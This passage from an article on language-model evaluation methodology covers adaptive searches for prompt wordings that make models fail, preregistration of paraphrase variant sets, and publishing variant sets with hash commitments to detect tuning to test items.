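The study concerned labelling tasks, not rankings of models, and the method needs care when applied to comparisons. An evaluator who fixed the variants before model D's release can't have chosen them to suit D. But if the evaluator had already run models A, B and C, they could have chosen the variants to suit one of those, which would put D at a disadvantage. Pilot work is safer on models that won't be in the comparison.

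### What an adaptive search can establish

Searching for failures is still worth doing, because a fixed set can miss a rare one. If 1% of wordings make a model fail, a random set of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one. A search that uses the results of earlier attempts can focus on the kinds of change most likely to cause failures. Zhu and colleagues tried seven methods in *PromptRobust*, and the two that searched for harmful synonyms produced the largest average drops in performance. A company that wants to fix problems before customers find them should search as thoroughly as it can.

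A search for wordings that make a model fail can show that such a wording exists. One example is enough, provided that the wording keeps the original meaning, the failure recurs when the evaluator repeats the call, and the scorer was right to mark the answer wrong. The search does not show how common such wordings are. If 12 of the 500 wordings tested led to failures, it doesn't follow that 2.4% of users' prompts would fail, because the search was steered towards failures.

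A worst case found by search is weak evidence about which of two models is more robust. Even with the same number of attempts for each model, the search may be better at exploiting one model's weaknesses than the other's. Running the same search on both does support the narrower claim that this method finds failures faster in one than in the other.

To learn more from a discovered wording, an evaluator can turn it into a hypothesis and test it on new data. Suppose a search finds that model A does badly under a wording with a line of dashes before the question.

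1. Run the wording again on items that the search didn't use, because the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck.
2. If the low score persists, write down the suspected cause, here the line of dashes.
3. Generate 20 new wordings, and make a second copy of each that differs only in having the dashes. Check all 40 for equivalence and freeze the set.
4. Run every model on the frozen set with more fresh items, and report the average difference between the two copies.

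If model A averages 79% without the dashes and 66% with them, while B averages 77% and 76%, the evaluator has good evidence that the dashes hurt A more than B. These wordings should stay out of the main average, because an earlier failure is the only reason they are in the set. How much they matter in practice depends on how often users write that way, which a company can estimate from its logs.

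### A workable protocol

The main safeguard is to make the decisions before running any of the compared models. Vaccaro recommends listing every variant in advance and reporting the results for all of them, including those that contradict the hypothesis. For a comparison of A, B and C, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Population of wordings | Paraphrases of the instruction, with layout changes as a separate group |
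| Generator | Name and version of the language model, its settings, and the full text of the request |
| Number | Generate 30 paraphrases and keep the first 20 that pass the check; the same for layouts |
| Equivalence check | Two reviewers read every variant, and a rejection by either removes it for all models |
| Exclusions | Repeat a failed call once; count unreadable outputs as wrong and report their share |
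| Scorer | Version of the program, or the judging model and its full prompt |
| Summaries | Mean over paraphrases as the main result; standard deviation and minimum as secondary results |
| Reference prompt | The benchmark's published wording |

The record should also list the model versions, the items, and the comparison that will decide the main question, such as A's mean lead over B with a 95% interval.

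The reviewers should not be able to see any scores, and the simplest way to ensure this is to finish the check before the first run. If someone questions a variant later, a person who hasn't seen the results should review it together with several unquestioned variants, in random order. That gives the variants that helped a model the same scrutiny as those that hurt it.

The record also needs a date that others can verify, which public registries such as OSF and AsPredicted provide. Plans can still change afterwards, as long as the report states what changed and why. Vaccaro also allows staged designs, where the evaluator writes the decision rule in advance, such as switching to a harder set of items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

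Any analysis chosen after the results are seen is exploratory, and the report should label it that way. If the evaluator notices afterwards that model A does badly with layout changes, that is worth reporting as a finding to test on new variants. The report should also list every variant that anyone ran, including pilots and rejected paraphrases, with its scores. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they prefer and check whether the chosen one is unusually favourable to one model.

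Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because such experiments make it easy to try hundreds of versions and report one. Publishing the code isn't a substitute for preregistration, because it lets others repeat the reported version but doesn't reveal the versions that came before it.

A more serious objection is that a dishonest evaluator can explore first and register afterwards, or register many plans and mention only the successful one. Requiring evaluators to disclose earlier pilot tests makes it harder to explore first without lying outright. AsPredicted discourages multiple registrations by blocking nearly identical submissions, and OSF does so by making registrations public after an embargo. Evaluators can still get around these measures, but lying in writing is riskier than leaving something out.

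### Publishing or withholding the variants

Publishing a variant set lets other people look for faulty paraphrases that reviewers missed. But a published set can end up in training data. Models might then improve on those 20 wordings but not on others, so the set would no longer measure sensitivity to wording in general. Withholding the set prevents this, but readers then have to trust that the variants are sound. Withholding also doesn't remove the bias from picking the highest of many scores. Xu and colleagues point out that this bias comes from sampling noise, so it persists on private benchmarks too.

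The evaluator can avoid most of this conflict by withholding the set only temporarily. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes the plan, the recipe for generating variants, a few examples and a cryptographic hash of the full set. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. After the results are out, the evaluator releases the variants, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the set has not changed. An embargoed registration achieves much the same thing.

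The next evaluation then uses new variants from the same recipe. Running some of the old ones alongside them helps check whether a model was trained on the published set. If a new model scores 5 points higher on the old wordings than on the new ones, while models from before the release score the same on both, the new model has probably been tuned to the published wordings. This requires generating and checking a new set, which is realistic for 20 instruction templates that two people can read in an hour, but much harder for a benchmark like LALA with over two thousand reworded questions. Evaluators with a set that large may have to keep part of it private for longer and let independent reviewers inspect that part under an agreement not to share it.
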